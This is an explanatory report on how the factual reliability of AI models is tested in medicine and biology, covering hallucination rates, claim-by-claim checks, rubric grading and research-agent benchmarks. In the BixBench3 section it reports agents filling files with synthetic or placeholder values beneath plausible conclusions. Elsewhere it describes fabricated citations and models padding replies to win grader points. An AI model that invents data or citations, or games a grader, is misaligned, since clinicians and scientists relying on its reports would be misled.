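Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gave about 20 more correct answers and about 20 more false ones. The net score gives correct and false answers equal weight, but a doctor looking up drug doses would probably give false answers more. With a penalty of 3 points per false answer, Fable would score about 2 and Argon about 42, though the models might have abstained more if their instructions had stated that penalty.

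A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still be wrong in most of the answers it gives. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, at 26%, but its knowledge was so limited that it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Fable 5.1, tested on the later set, also answered about 22% incorrectly, but it answered 68% correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with search tools, since a model that can identify gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing information.

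Net scores have improved quickly. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 was among the most accurate, with 39% correct, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave false answers to about half of all questions. The best net score that year was 4.8. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on a set from which the easiest questions had been removed.

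### Why the rate is not an error rate for ordinary use

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, on a test designed to be hard, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. The rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, which may happen much less often in ordinary use.

Reported hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a rate of 4.2% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later the same afternoon. It also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 51% for the same model.

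These figures don't have to conflict. If GPT-6 Astra didn't know the answer to 4% of ordinary questions and guessed on half of those, about 2% of its answers would be false. But the reported figure halved in an afternoon, which shows that it depends heavily on how OpenAI measures it. A hospital would need to know which questions OpenAI used and what it counted as an error before relying on the 2%.

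The results on AA-Omniscience could also be too favourable. The instructions tell the model to abstain if it isn't confident, and few doctors include that instruction when they ask a question. Moon's experiments showed that abstention can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a rate measured with one prompt may not apply to another. The published rates average over all six fields. In 2025, models from three different companies led in different fields, so the model with the best average isn't necessarily the best on health.

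### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long reply can contain errors alongside a correct answer, and short questions can't measure how many. To count them, researchers split the reply into separate claims and check whether evidence supports each one. The reply's *precision* is the share of checked claims that are supported.

This is how the reply about the warfarin patient would fare:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
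|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the most likely cause | Drug references list the interaction | Supported |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin | Drug references describe the mechanism | Supported |
| Fosfomycin has the same effect | It has little effect on warfarin | Contradicted |
| The warfarin dose can stay as it is | Guidelines advise skipping one or two doses | Contradicted |
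| A 2019 trial by Hartwell found that the INR returned to normal within two days | No database lists the trial | Not supported |

Its precision is 2/5, or 40%, although the exam would have given it full marks.

Choices at each step affect the result. The second claim came from a clause beginning with "which", so the checker had to put the drug's name back in before looking for evidence. Splitting the text more finely can change the score of the same reply. If the checker also counted "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic" as a claim implied by the first sentence, precision would rise to 3/6, or 50%. A claim can also be true even though the checker finds no support for it, for instance because the evidence is in a journal it can't search.

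Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this method with *FActScore*. They had models write biographies and checked each small claim against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. An automated version gave scores within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

The following year, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. Its system, SAFE, used a language model to split each reply into claims, rewrite each claim so that it made sense alone, search for evidence and give a verdict. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged that SAFE had been right in 76. The annotators were crowd workers, so the results don't show how SAFE would compare with a pharmacist in checking a claim about a drug interaction.

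Precision alone rewards short answers. A reply that contained only the first sentence about the warfarin patient would score 100%. Wei, Yang and colleagues therefore added a measure of *recall*, based on the number of supported claims a user would want, K. If a reply has S supported claims and its precision is P, then

> R = min(S/K, 1)
>
> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set at 8, the full reply has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 2/8, or 0.25, so its F1 is 0.31. The first sentence alone has an F1 of 0.40. A reply with eight supported claims out of ten would score 0.89. But this kind of recall counts any supported claim, so six true sentences about the history of warfarin would raise it as much as advice to repeat the INR test and check for bleeding.

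Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, used the method to check whether sources support what models write about medicine. They collected about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' replies to 800 medical questions. GPT-4o with web search did best, but its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one such statement. The automated verdicts agreed with a consensus of physicians 88% of the time. These models are now old, and a statement can be medically correct even if the cited source doesn't support it.

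At 95% precision, a reply with 20 claims contains one error on average, and that error could be in the dose. One solution is to fail the whole reply for a single serious error. Artificial Analysis does this in a test on long medical records, where an answer passes only if at least two of three model judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

### Grading by rubric in HealthBench

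OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, May 2025) checks for omissions more directly. It contains 5,000 health conversations on subjects from emergency referrals to global health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. The grading rubrics, which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote, contain 48,562 different criteria.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge marks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

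An invented rubric for the warfarin patient might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Names trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as the likely cause | 5 | yes |
| Advises skipping warfarin and repeating the INR test | 8 | no |
| Mentions checking for bleeding | 7 | no |
| Advises continuing warfarin at the same dose | −9 | yes |

The reply earns 5 − 9 = −4 points out of a possible 20, a score of −20%. The rubric detects the two omissions, which precision missed, and gives the dangerous advice more weight than the other errors. But no criterion mentions fosfomycin or the invented trial, so these two errors do not lower the score. A claim-by-claim check would find both. The two methods measure different parts of factual reliability, and HealthBench also gives points for qualities that have little to do with facts, such as clear communication.

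Arora and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on whether replies met certain shared criteria. GPT-4.1 had a *macro F1* of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This measure averages the grader's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, balancing missed cases against false alarms. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This supports using the model in place of a single physician, but it also shows that physicians often disagree about such judgments.

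In the original results, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5, released that August, scored 46%. The scores show progress on one scale, but replies lose points for omissions as well as falsehoods, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it gave wrong advice in 54% of hard cases.

A long reply has more chances to meet a criterion than a short one, so a model could raise its score by writing more. Artificial Analysis now runs a version that adjusts for length. GPT-4.1 still grades the 5,000 conversations, but GPT-5.4 grades a newer set of 525, HealthBench Professional. Scores from before and after the adjustment, or from different judges, aren't directly comparable.

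### Whether exam scores predict these results

Few studies have compared multiple-choice accuracy with hallucination rates, claim-level precision or rubric scores across many models. Most of the evidence is indirect.

Jackson and colleagues compared net scores on AA-Omniscience with their firm's general index, which at the time combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. A high index score didn't reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index but guessed so often that their net scores were poor, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than several models that ranked above it on the index.

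This is only weak evidence about multiple choice, because the other eight tests covered areas such as coding, tool use and mathematics, and a model could rank high because of those. The current index can't settle the question either, because it contains no multiple-choice tests. AA-Omniscience also now makes up 15% of the index, so some agreement between the two is guaranteed.

*Medmarks* is closer to medicine, and its rankings on exam-style and open-ended tasks agreed only moderately. But its judges graded the quality of clinical notes and replies to patients, and factual accuracy is one part of that quality.

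Knowing more facts doesn't seem to make a model more willing to admit ignorance. Among the four models with both figures in autumn 2026, the more accurate a model was, the higher its hallucination rate. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and these were chosen because each did well on at least one measure, which tends to create such a pattern by excluding models that did poorly on both. However, *Honesty over Accuracy* reports almost no abstentions on MedQA, which also suggests that knowledge doesn't make models more willing to admit ignorance.

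MedQA has also become too easy to test this in the best models. Bruce reported that Darwin answered every question correctly, which leaves no failures from which to calculate its hallucination rate on the exam.

Accuracy sets an upper limit on the share of false answers. A model that answers 95% of a hospital's questions correctly can give false answers to at most 5%, however readily it guesses. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would give about 3 false answers per 100 questions, compared with about 0.2 at a rate of 4%. The limit holds only if the accuracy was measured on open answers to similar questions. The twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested averaged 82.3% with answer options and 50.9% without them. The first score would suggest at most 18 false answers per 100 questions, but the second allows up to 49.

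## How research agents are tested beyond multiple choice

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent ten years of records and asks which antibiotic most often preceded a dangerous rise in INR among its patients on warfarin. If the question comes with four options, the agent can pick trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without opening the records, because textbooks describe the interaction. Or it could run a faulty analysis that counts every blood test as a separate patient and still arrive at the same drug. A program that checks only the chosen letter would mark the answer correct in both cases.

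An agent may search, read and run code before it answers, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps. Researchers also check which paper an agent cites, what files it produces, or whether each statement in its report is accurate. Many of these tests come from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and Edison Scientific, a company with some of the same leading researchers. The two organisations often also built the systems being tested.

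### Precision and accuracy on LitQA2

In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2, a FutureHouse agent, in several ways. The agent's language models are now old, but few studies show so clearly what each kind of test adds.

PaperQA2 is an agent that answers questions using scientific papers. It turns a question into keywords, searches for papers and cuts them into excerpts. A language model then summarises the most promising excerpts and scores their relevance. If there is too little evidence, the agent can search again with other keywords or follow the citations of a useful paper. It then writes an answer from the best summaries. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question.

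The team wrote a question set, LitQA2, that requires this searching. Its 248 multiple-choice questions ask about minor findings in recent biology papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. The writers dropped questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. The options include "Insufficient information to answer this question", so the agent can abstain.

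PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2% on the questions it answered. Its accuracy over all questions was only 66.0%, because it abstained on 21.9% of them. Out of 248 questions, it answered about 194 and got about 165 of those right:

> 248 × (1 − 0.219) ≈ 194
>
> 194 × 0.852 ≈ 165
>
> 165 / 248 ≈ 66.5%

The reported accuracy is half a point lower, which is within the variation between the team's three runs.

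Nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one, answered samples of the same questions. They had about a week and could use any search tool except AI. Their accuracy was 67.7%, almost the same as the agent's, but their precision was 73.8%. The two figures together give the approximate results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
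| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| People | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 and the people tied on accuracy, but the people gave twice as many false answers. Some of that difference may come from incentives. The team paid people a bonus for each correct answer and deducted nothing for a wrong one, so guessing could only increase their pay. PaperQA2's instructions were to reply that it could not answer if the evidence was insufficient.

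The team could also trade accuracy against precision by changing how many evidence summaries PaperQA2 used to write its answer. Accuracy was highest with 5 summaries, and precision was highest with 15.

### Whether the agent found the right paper

LitQA2 also records the DOI, a permanent identifier, of the paper each question came from, so a program can check whether the agent cited that paper. Skarlinski and colleagues call the share of questions that pass this check *recall*. They also traced the paper through each stage of the agent's work, which shows whether the search missed it, a later ranking step discarded it, or the agent had it but did not cite it.

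PaperQA2 sometimes chose the correct option without finding the paper the question was based on. The team gives three explanations: another source contained the same information, another source ruled out the wrong options, or the agent found enough to make a confident guess. For example, a question might ask which of four genes a 2023 paper linked to drug resistance. If older papers rule out three of the genes, the agent can pick the fourth without finding the 2023 paper.

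The answer options may also help an agent search. If the options are four gene names, the agent can use them as keywords, but a scientist asking the same question in ordinary work wouldn't supply them. LitQA2 did not include an open version of its questions that could measure this effect.

A source check wrongly fails an agent that cites a different paper with the same finding, although the question writers tried to prevent this by choosing findings that appear in only one paper. An agent can also cite the right paper but misread it, so the test has to check both the source and the answer.

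### A fresh set of questions and a leak

Developers who adjust an agent based on its score on one question set may fit it to those questions. To test for this, the team wrote 101 new questions after finishing most of the engineering. They compared three versions of the agent, each using a different language model, on the new questions and the earlier 147. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

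| Model | Accuracy, old → new | Precision, old → new | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% → 54.5% | 93.9% → 82.6% | 4 → 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% → 59.4% | 93.2% → 83.0% | 4 → 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.4% → 63.7% | 91.3% → 81.8% | 6 → 14 |

Skarlinski and colleagues concluded from the similar accuracies that they had not overfitted the agent to the old questions. But precision fell by about 10 points in all three versions, and wrong answers more than doubled. The new questions may have been more misleading. The engineering may also have fitted the agent's decisions about when to abstain too closely to the old questions. In either case, accuracy alone did not show a change that matters to anyone relying on the agent's answers.

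Leaked answers then spoiled part of the human comparison. In a later round, several people scored above 90% on questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. The team found that websites had copied some of the questions from GitHub, a public site for code and data, so a Google search returned the answers. The team excluded the affected scores. PaperQA2 was unaffected because it did not use Google, but any agent with web search may find a test's answers while taking it, even if its language model never saw the test during training.

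### Checking statements in WikiCrow articles

Scientists often want a summary of a topic, which can't be given as a multiple-choice answer. The team therefore built WikiCrow, which runs PaperQA2 several times to write a Wikipedia-style article about a human gene. It wrote articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia pages, and four experts graded statements from both sets of articles.

The team hid where each statement came from by removing formatting and replacing the references with numbers in a uniform style. The experts then checked whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it.

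| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with a usable verdict | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Precision (supported share of cited statements) | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The experts had to judge whether each statement was correct *as cited*, even if they knew it to be true or false for other reasons. A true statement therefore failed if it had the wrong reference, or if it cited a whole database without identifying the evidence in it. The test applies the claim-by-claim method to an agent's citations, and Wikipedia's 71.2% reflects how often its statements were judged correct as cited, not how much of it is true.

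The team attributed 12 of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements to reasoning errors, such as claims that went beyond the source. Another 10 had the wrong citation, and one was trivial. The team attributed 26 of Wikipedia's 42 unsupported statements to reasoning errors and the other 16 to citation errors. By this count, about 7% of WikiCrow's statements and 15% of Wikipedia's contained a reasoning error.

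The blind comparison is good evidence that the agent's citations were more dependable than Wikipedia's on these genes. The individual grades are less certain, since the experts agreed on only 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. Nobody checked whether the articles left anything out, such as a gene's best-known link to disease.

### Testing whether an agent can find contradictions

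ContraCrow, another system built on PaperQA2, takes claims from a paper and searches the literature for evidence against them. It rates each claim from 0 to 10, and the team counted a rating of 8 or more as a contradiction.

To create claims with known answers, the team turned half of the LitQA2 questions it used into true statements and half into false ones. (The question "what color is grass?" would become either "grass is green" or "grass is purple".) ContraCrow was right about 73% of the statements. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 88% of the time, and it wrongly flagged only 7% of true statements. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these rates imply that it found only about half of the false ones:

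> 0.07 × 0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 0.51

The team also wrote 42 claims about which it believed nobody had published evidence. ContraCrow correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them.

Real papers have no answer key, so experts reviewed 100 contradictions that ContraCrow had found in 93 biology papers. They agreed with 70 of them. They agreed as often when ContraCrow had rated its confidence 8 as when it had rated it 9 or 10.

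In that review, the experts could read ContraCrow's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. The team ran a second test with 30 claims, giving experts the same excerpts that ContraCrow had seen but not its reasoning or verdict. Pairs of experts agreed on 75.5% of claims, while experts and ContraCrow agreed on 60.4%. The second test included claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, so its 60.4% and the first review's 70% measure different things. Still, experts agreed with each other more often than with ContraCrow, which is evidence that the agent was less reliable than the first review suggested. The researchers think ContraCrow was overconfident.

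### Three ways to score an answer on BixBench

BixBench, which FutureHouse and its collaborators introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can produce a result from data, whereas literature questions test whether it can find a published one. The agent receives data files from a biological study and has to write and run code to answer a question about them, such as what percentage of the genes whose activity changed in one bacterial strain also changed activity in another.

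Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe its three scoring modes:

- **Open answer.** The agent reports a result such as "42.5%", and a model judge compares it with an expert's reference answer.
- **Choice with refusal.** After the analysis, a second model receives the agent's answer and a list of options, and selects one. The list includes "insufficient information".
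- **Choice without refusal.** The second model has to select one of the substantive options.

Unlike in LitQA2, the agent sees the options only after it has finished its analysis, so it can't use them to choose a method or spot a wrong result. Any difference between the three scores must therefore come from the grading and the final selection.

| | Open answer | Choice with refusal | Choice without refusal |
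|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models in the original tests | about 17% | 21–25% | 33–40% |
| Deep Research, early 2026 | 48.8% | 55.1% | 64.4% |

The early open-answer figure comes from *Speak to a Protein* (2025), and the other figures come from Weidener and colleagues, who built Deep Research. The multiple-choice scores in the two rows are not strictly comparable, because the second model also received the agent's code and results in the original procedure, whereas Weidener and colleagues gave it only the written answer.

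Deep Research scored 15.6 points higher on multiple choice without a refusal option than on open answers. If the questions had four options, blind guesses on every question it failed in the open mode would raise its score from 48.8% to 61.6%. That leaves less than 3 points of the gain for other causes, such as results that were slightly off the reference but closer to it than to any distractor. The open-answer score is therefore the relevant one for a scientist who needs the actual percentage.

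The refusal option is meant to test whether an agent abstains when its evidence is too weak. But in Weidener and colleagues' version, a separate model that didn't do the analysis selects the answer. If the agent confidently reports "61%" and no option is near 61%, that model may choose "insufficient information" even though the agent expressed no doubt. The 55.1% is therefore a poor measure of whether Deep Research abstains when it should.

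### When a correct answer doesn't mean a valid analysis

By September 2026, open-answer scores on BixBench had risen much further. In the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their multi-agent system answered 169 of 205 questions correctly (82.4%), compared with about 73% for an agent based on GPT-5.4 alone.

The same team audited BixBench and found that many questions have no single right answer. In some cases, the reference answer itself rests on a doubtful analysis:

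- A question about the severity of COVID-19 used a reference analysis that counted unrelated events, such as reactions at an injection site.
- A file labelled as chromosome lengths for the zebra finch was identical to the one for the jackdaw, a different bird.
- An analysis of bacterial colonies could treat several images of one plate as independent experiments, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

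An agent that avoided these problems could lose the point by getting a different number from the reference, while one that repeated them would gain it. An agent can also match the reference by luck. One reference analysis splits the data at random without fixing the random seed, the number that makes the split repeatable, so the same code can give different answers on different runs.

The audit also makes the 82.4% harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues used what they learned from it to write the "skills" that guide their agents, including notes on special conventions in some BixBench tasks. They say the skills do not contain memorised answers. When the agents ran on GPT-5.4, removing the skills specific to bioinformatics lowered the score from 79.0% to 60.0%. Much of that drop probably comes from losing useful general guidance, but some may come from losing familiarity with the test. Testing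 the agents on new questions, like the 101 that Skarlinski and colleagues wrote, would help separate the two.

Other researchers have used a smaller set, BixBench-Verified-50, that is meant to have fewer faulty questions. The agent in *Speak to a Protein* scored 78.5% on it, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. The set has only 50 questions, so each is worth 2 percentage points on a single run.

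### Comparing an agent's files with a published study

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) grades the files that an agent produces along the way, because a final number reveals little about the steps before it. Each of the 20 tasks comes from a published biology study. The agent gets the raw data, a research objective and instructions on method, and must produce 4 to 14 files, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two groups. A program compares each file with the published one, and the file passes if its similarity score is at least 0.80. Experts helped set this threshold so that a passing file preserves the main biological meaning.

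GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, scored 0.48, meaning that on average about half of its files passed. Models did worst on the largest datasets, averaging 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data. Files at least three steps from the raw data passed 24% of the time, compared with 36% for earlier files.

Checking the files can expose problems that a plausible final report would hide. A model judge reviewed each attempt and found that synthetic or placeholder outputs were especially common in the lowest-scoring attempts. An agent that fills a table with invented values may still write a sensible conclusion, but the table will not match the real one.

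This design can also mark good work as wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 overall partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks. An agent that chose a different but valid method could produce a different table, so Koch and colleagues had to specify the methods in advance. The score therefore measures how well an agent carries out someone else's plan, not whether it can choose a suitable method or a question worth asking. Any mistake in the published study also becomes part of the answer key.

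### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LAB-Bench, the 2024 collection that includes LitQA2, uses only multiple-choice questions to test practical biology tasks such as reading figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that some systems have come close to the maximum score or beaten people on parts of LAB-Bench. That spring, they released a successor with more than 1,900 tasks that require open answers, searches or complete designs.

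In late 2024, OpenAI made an open-answer version of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The LABBench2 version uses longer protocols, and sometimes the model has to find the mistake in a full document. The model must name one important error, because models otherwise tend to list several possible changes, one of which might happen to match the reference answer.

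Accuracy was between 26 and 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. The drop resembles the format gaps on medical exams, but LABBench2 changed many other things at the same time:

| Task | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in papers | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions, most of them new |
| Reading figures and tables | The image comes with the question | New questions, and the model may have to find the paper first |
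| Working with DNA | The sequence is in the prompt | The sequence may be in a file or an online database |
| Planning a cloning experiment | Questions about parts of a scenario | A complete protocol |

The total drop in scores does not isolate the effect of removing the answer options. LitQA3, the new literature set, includes a few reworded LitQA2 questions. Comparing scores on the two versions of those questions, with the same tools, would come closer to measuring that effect.

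LABBench2 isolates the effect of searching. Models answered each question about a figure or table with the image alone, with the whole paper, and with neither, in which case they had to find the paper themselves. Accuracy fell at each step. Models did well when given the right figure, but much worse when they had to find it. Since all three versions require an open answer, the drop shows that some of LABBench2's difficulty has nothing to do with answer options.

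Web search and the ability to run code helped on many tasks, but questions about scientific databases remained among the hardest. On these questions in LABBench2, Shao and colleagues' system averaged 27.6% with four language models, compared with 3.1% for the models alone.

LABBench2 also has questions about judging evidence, which matters as much in medicine as in biology. In these questions, a model is given a study that experts excluded from a systematic review and must explain why it was unsuitable for the research question. The model has to find the flaw itself because there is no list of options to reveal the possible flaws. However, it might lose the point for naming a real flaw that was not the experts' stated reason.

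### Programs that test a design

Some laboratory tasks have thousands of correct answers. PCR, a method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, needs two short pieces of DNA called primers that mark where the copying starts. Many pairs of primers will work for copying a whole gene, so a grader that accepted only one reference pair would reject most correct answers.

For such tasks, LABBench2 uses *verifier programs*, which test the design directly. In the PCR example, the program simulates the reaction and examines the copied stretch. Suppose the model must design primers that copy an entire gene 900 letters long. Primers that copy 1,050 or 1,120 letters pass if the copy includes the whole gene. A pair that starts 20 letters inside the gene fails, even if it looks almost identical to the reference answer.

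For cloning experiments, in which scientists insert DNA into a carrier molecule, the model writes every step in a simple formal language. The verifier then simulates the protocol from start to finish. Because the simulation tests what the design would do, it does not reward an answer for looking familiar. It also needs no expert to grade each attempt.

A verifier can enforce only the rules its programmers included, and some of those rules may rest on assumptions not stated in the question. Shao and colleagues reviewed 91 answers on DNA tasks, many of which allow several valid solutions, and accepted 63. These included 18 of 19 gene sequences that the model had rewritten to suit a particular organism. The reviewers had developed the system that wrote the answers, so independent biologists might have been stricter. However, the revised grading did not raise the system's overall score, which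 fell from 75.0% to 71.25% with GPT-5.5.

Passing the simulation also doesn't guarantee that the experiment will work. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out practical laboratory work, in which a reaction can fail for reasons that don't appear in any sequence file.

### Expert checks of long reports

Some agents write whole research reports, which no program can simulate. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then writes reports in which every statement links to code or a publication.

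Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to run their own analysis or search the literature themselves, and marked a statement as refuted if they got a different result. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the figure varied by type. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

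| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

This is a stricter test than WikiCrow's, because a statement can agree with its cited source and still be false. The result for interpretations is the most worrying, because scientists often want such a report to explain what the data mean. There were only 19 interpretations, though, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The researchers also selected the three reports as representative, and an agent is not always wrong when an expert gets a different result, as the BixBench audit showed.

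Mitchener and colleagues also tested whether Kosmos could reach conclusions that scientists had not yet published. They gave it measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, collected for a study of how cold protects the brain. Kosmos identified the same main chemical pathway as the original scientists, and nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched theirs. An agent can't find an unpublished answer online, so this test guards well against contamination. But this result was one of seven discoveries the team chose to present, and we can't use them to estimate how often Kosmos fails.

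OpenScholar, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others, writes shorter answers that combine findings from many papers. In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), 16 scientists compared the system's answers with 108 written by experts, who typically spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% when it ran on a small model the team had trained. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without a search system about 32% of the time.

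Preference is a weak test of factual reliability. Asai and colleagues credit OpenScholar's success partly to broader coverage and better organisation, and a reader may prefer a longer answer without noticing an error in it. They therefore measured citations separately. OpenScholar cited sources about as accurately as the experts did, while GPT-4o without search invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked for recent literature. That is far more than Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 in 2023, so the rate depends heavily on what the model is asked to cite. Both results are now dated, but checking that a cited paper exists is still an easy first test for any system.

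### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with an option to abstain (LitQA2) | Wrong answers, and how often the agent abstains | Right options reached by elimination |
| Source check (LitQA2) | Failure to find or cite the required paper | A misreading of that paper |
| Open answer against a reference (BixBench, parts of LABBench2) | Success that depended on seeing the options | A faulty analysis that gives the reference answer |
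| Comparison of files (BixBench3) | Errors and invented data in intermediate results | Poor choice of question or method, and errors in the original study |
| Verifier program (parts of LABBench2) | Designs that break the programmed rules | Failures that occur only in the laboratory |
| Check of statements against citations (WikiCrow) | Claims that the source does not support | Errors in the source, and omissions |
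| Independent check of statements (Kosmos) | False results and unjustified interpretations | Omissions |
| Expert preference (OpenScholar) | Answers that readers find incomplete or badly organised | Errors that readers do not notice |

The agent that counted every blood test as a separate patient would pass most of these tests, because it names the right drug with or without answer options and can cite a real paper on the interaction. If someone had already done the analysis correctly, comparing the agent's files with theirs would reveal that its table contained far more patients than the hospital treated. Otherwise, an expert would have to repeat the analysis from the records, as the scientists who checked Kosmos did.

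## How clinical systems are tested in conversations and on patient records

The warfarin question includes the man's INR before and after the antibiotic and when he started taking it. A real patient might tell a chatbot only that his gums bleed when he brushes his teeth. He may not know his INR, and he may not mention the antibiotic because he sees no connection. The chatbot has to ask about both before it has information like that in the exam question.

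### From a written case to a conversation

An exam case, or *vignette*, contains findings that someone has already collected, selected and put into medical terms. The selection is itself a clue, because the writer usually has a reason for including even a minor detail, such as a patient's blankets.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues turn one such vignette into a conversation. The vignette describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care with a sudden rash. In the conversation, the patient first says only that he has blisters on his chest and arms, and the model has to find out the rest.

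| What the vignette states | What has to happen in a conversation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He had bowel surgery, followed by sepsis and respiratory failure | He explains this in his own words | He says that he has "just been in the hospital", and the model doesn't ask why |
| He has had fevers | The model asks about fever | It asks only about his skin |
| He is wrapped tightly in blankets | The model asks, or he thinks of mentioning it | Neither happens, because blankets seem irrelevant |
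| The blisters break only under firm pressure | Someone presses them and reports the result | He guesses, or the model never asks |

The model also has to decide when to stop asking questions, then combine the answers from several messages. In this example, its diagnosis was miliaria crystallina, a rash in which trapped sweat forms blisters.

### Separating the effect of conversation from the effect of the options

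Johri and colleagues built a test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One language model played the patient, answering questions in everyday language from the vignette. Another compared the written diagnoses with the correct ones. The tested models saw each case as a vignette and as a conversation, with and without four answer options. GPT-4 did best:

| | With options | Without options | Format gap |
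|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% | 33.4 |
| Conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% | 36.3 |
| Loss from conversation | 19.3 | 22.2 | |

The two effects are nearly additive. Removing the answer options accounts for 60 to 65% of the total fall in accuracy from 82.0% to 26.4%, depending on which change is made first, and conversation accounts for the rest. An exam score therefore overstates accuracy in this setting, and removing the options from the test would correct only part of the overstatement.

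A model could be less accurate in conversation because it doesn't obtain the facts or because it can't put them together. To test this, Johri and colleagues rewrote each conversation as a single paragraph containing only what the simulated patient had revealed. With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% in conversation to 66.9% on the summaries, so scattered information explains about 4 points of the 19-point drop. The other 15 points probably come mostly from details that never came up. Without answer options, the summaries made no significant difference.

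Dermatologists read a sample of GPT-4's conversations about skin diseases and found the relevant history complete in 71% of them. They could name a single most likely diagnosis from only 53% of the conversations. In the others, GPT-4 had stopped asking questions too early.

Some of the drop in accuracy comes from the test itself. When a model asked about something that wasn't in the vignette, the simulated patient sometimes denied having the symptom, which could lead the model to rule out the right disease. Some vignettes also fitted several diagnoses without the answer options. But removing the options doesn't always lower scores. Dermatologists scored 86% on the dermatology vignettes with options and 87% without, although they were specialists working in their own field.

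Models newer than GPT-4 still seem to interview patients less well than clinicians do. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures, the trainees beat the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 points, and the experts beat it by 37. The best models did better than the experts on ratings of expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but worse on interviewing.

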